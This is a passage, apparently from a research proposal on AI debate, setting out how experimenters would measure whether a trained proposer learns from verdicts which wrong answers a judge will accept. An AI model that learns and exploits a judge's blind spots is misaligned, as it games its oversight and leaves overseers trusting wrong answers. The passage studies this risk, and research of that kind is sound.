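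For every debate between trained debaters, the experimenters would record whether the answer was correct and whether the judge accepted it. They would also train the model with an answer checker on the same questions to see how many errors come from the model's limits. Finally, they would measure the honesty rate on a set of fresh questions, used only once, and measure transfer on a set from another subject.

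The most informative result would be a plot of two rates on held-out questions against m, the number of training debates. One is the rate of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the other is the rate of wrong answers that it accepts. If the proposer only needs more practice, both should fall as m grows. If the rate of accepted wrong answers rises, the proposer is learning from the additional verdicts what the judge will miss.
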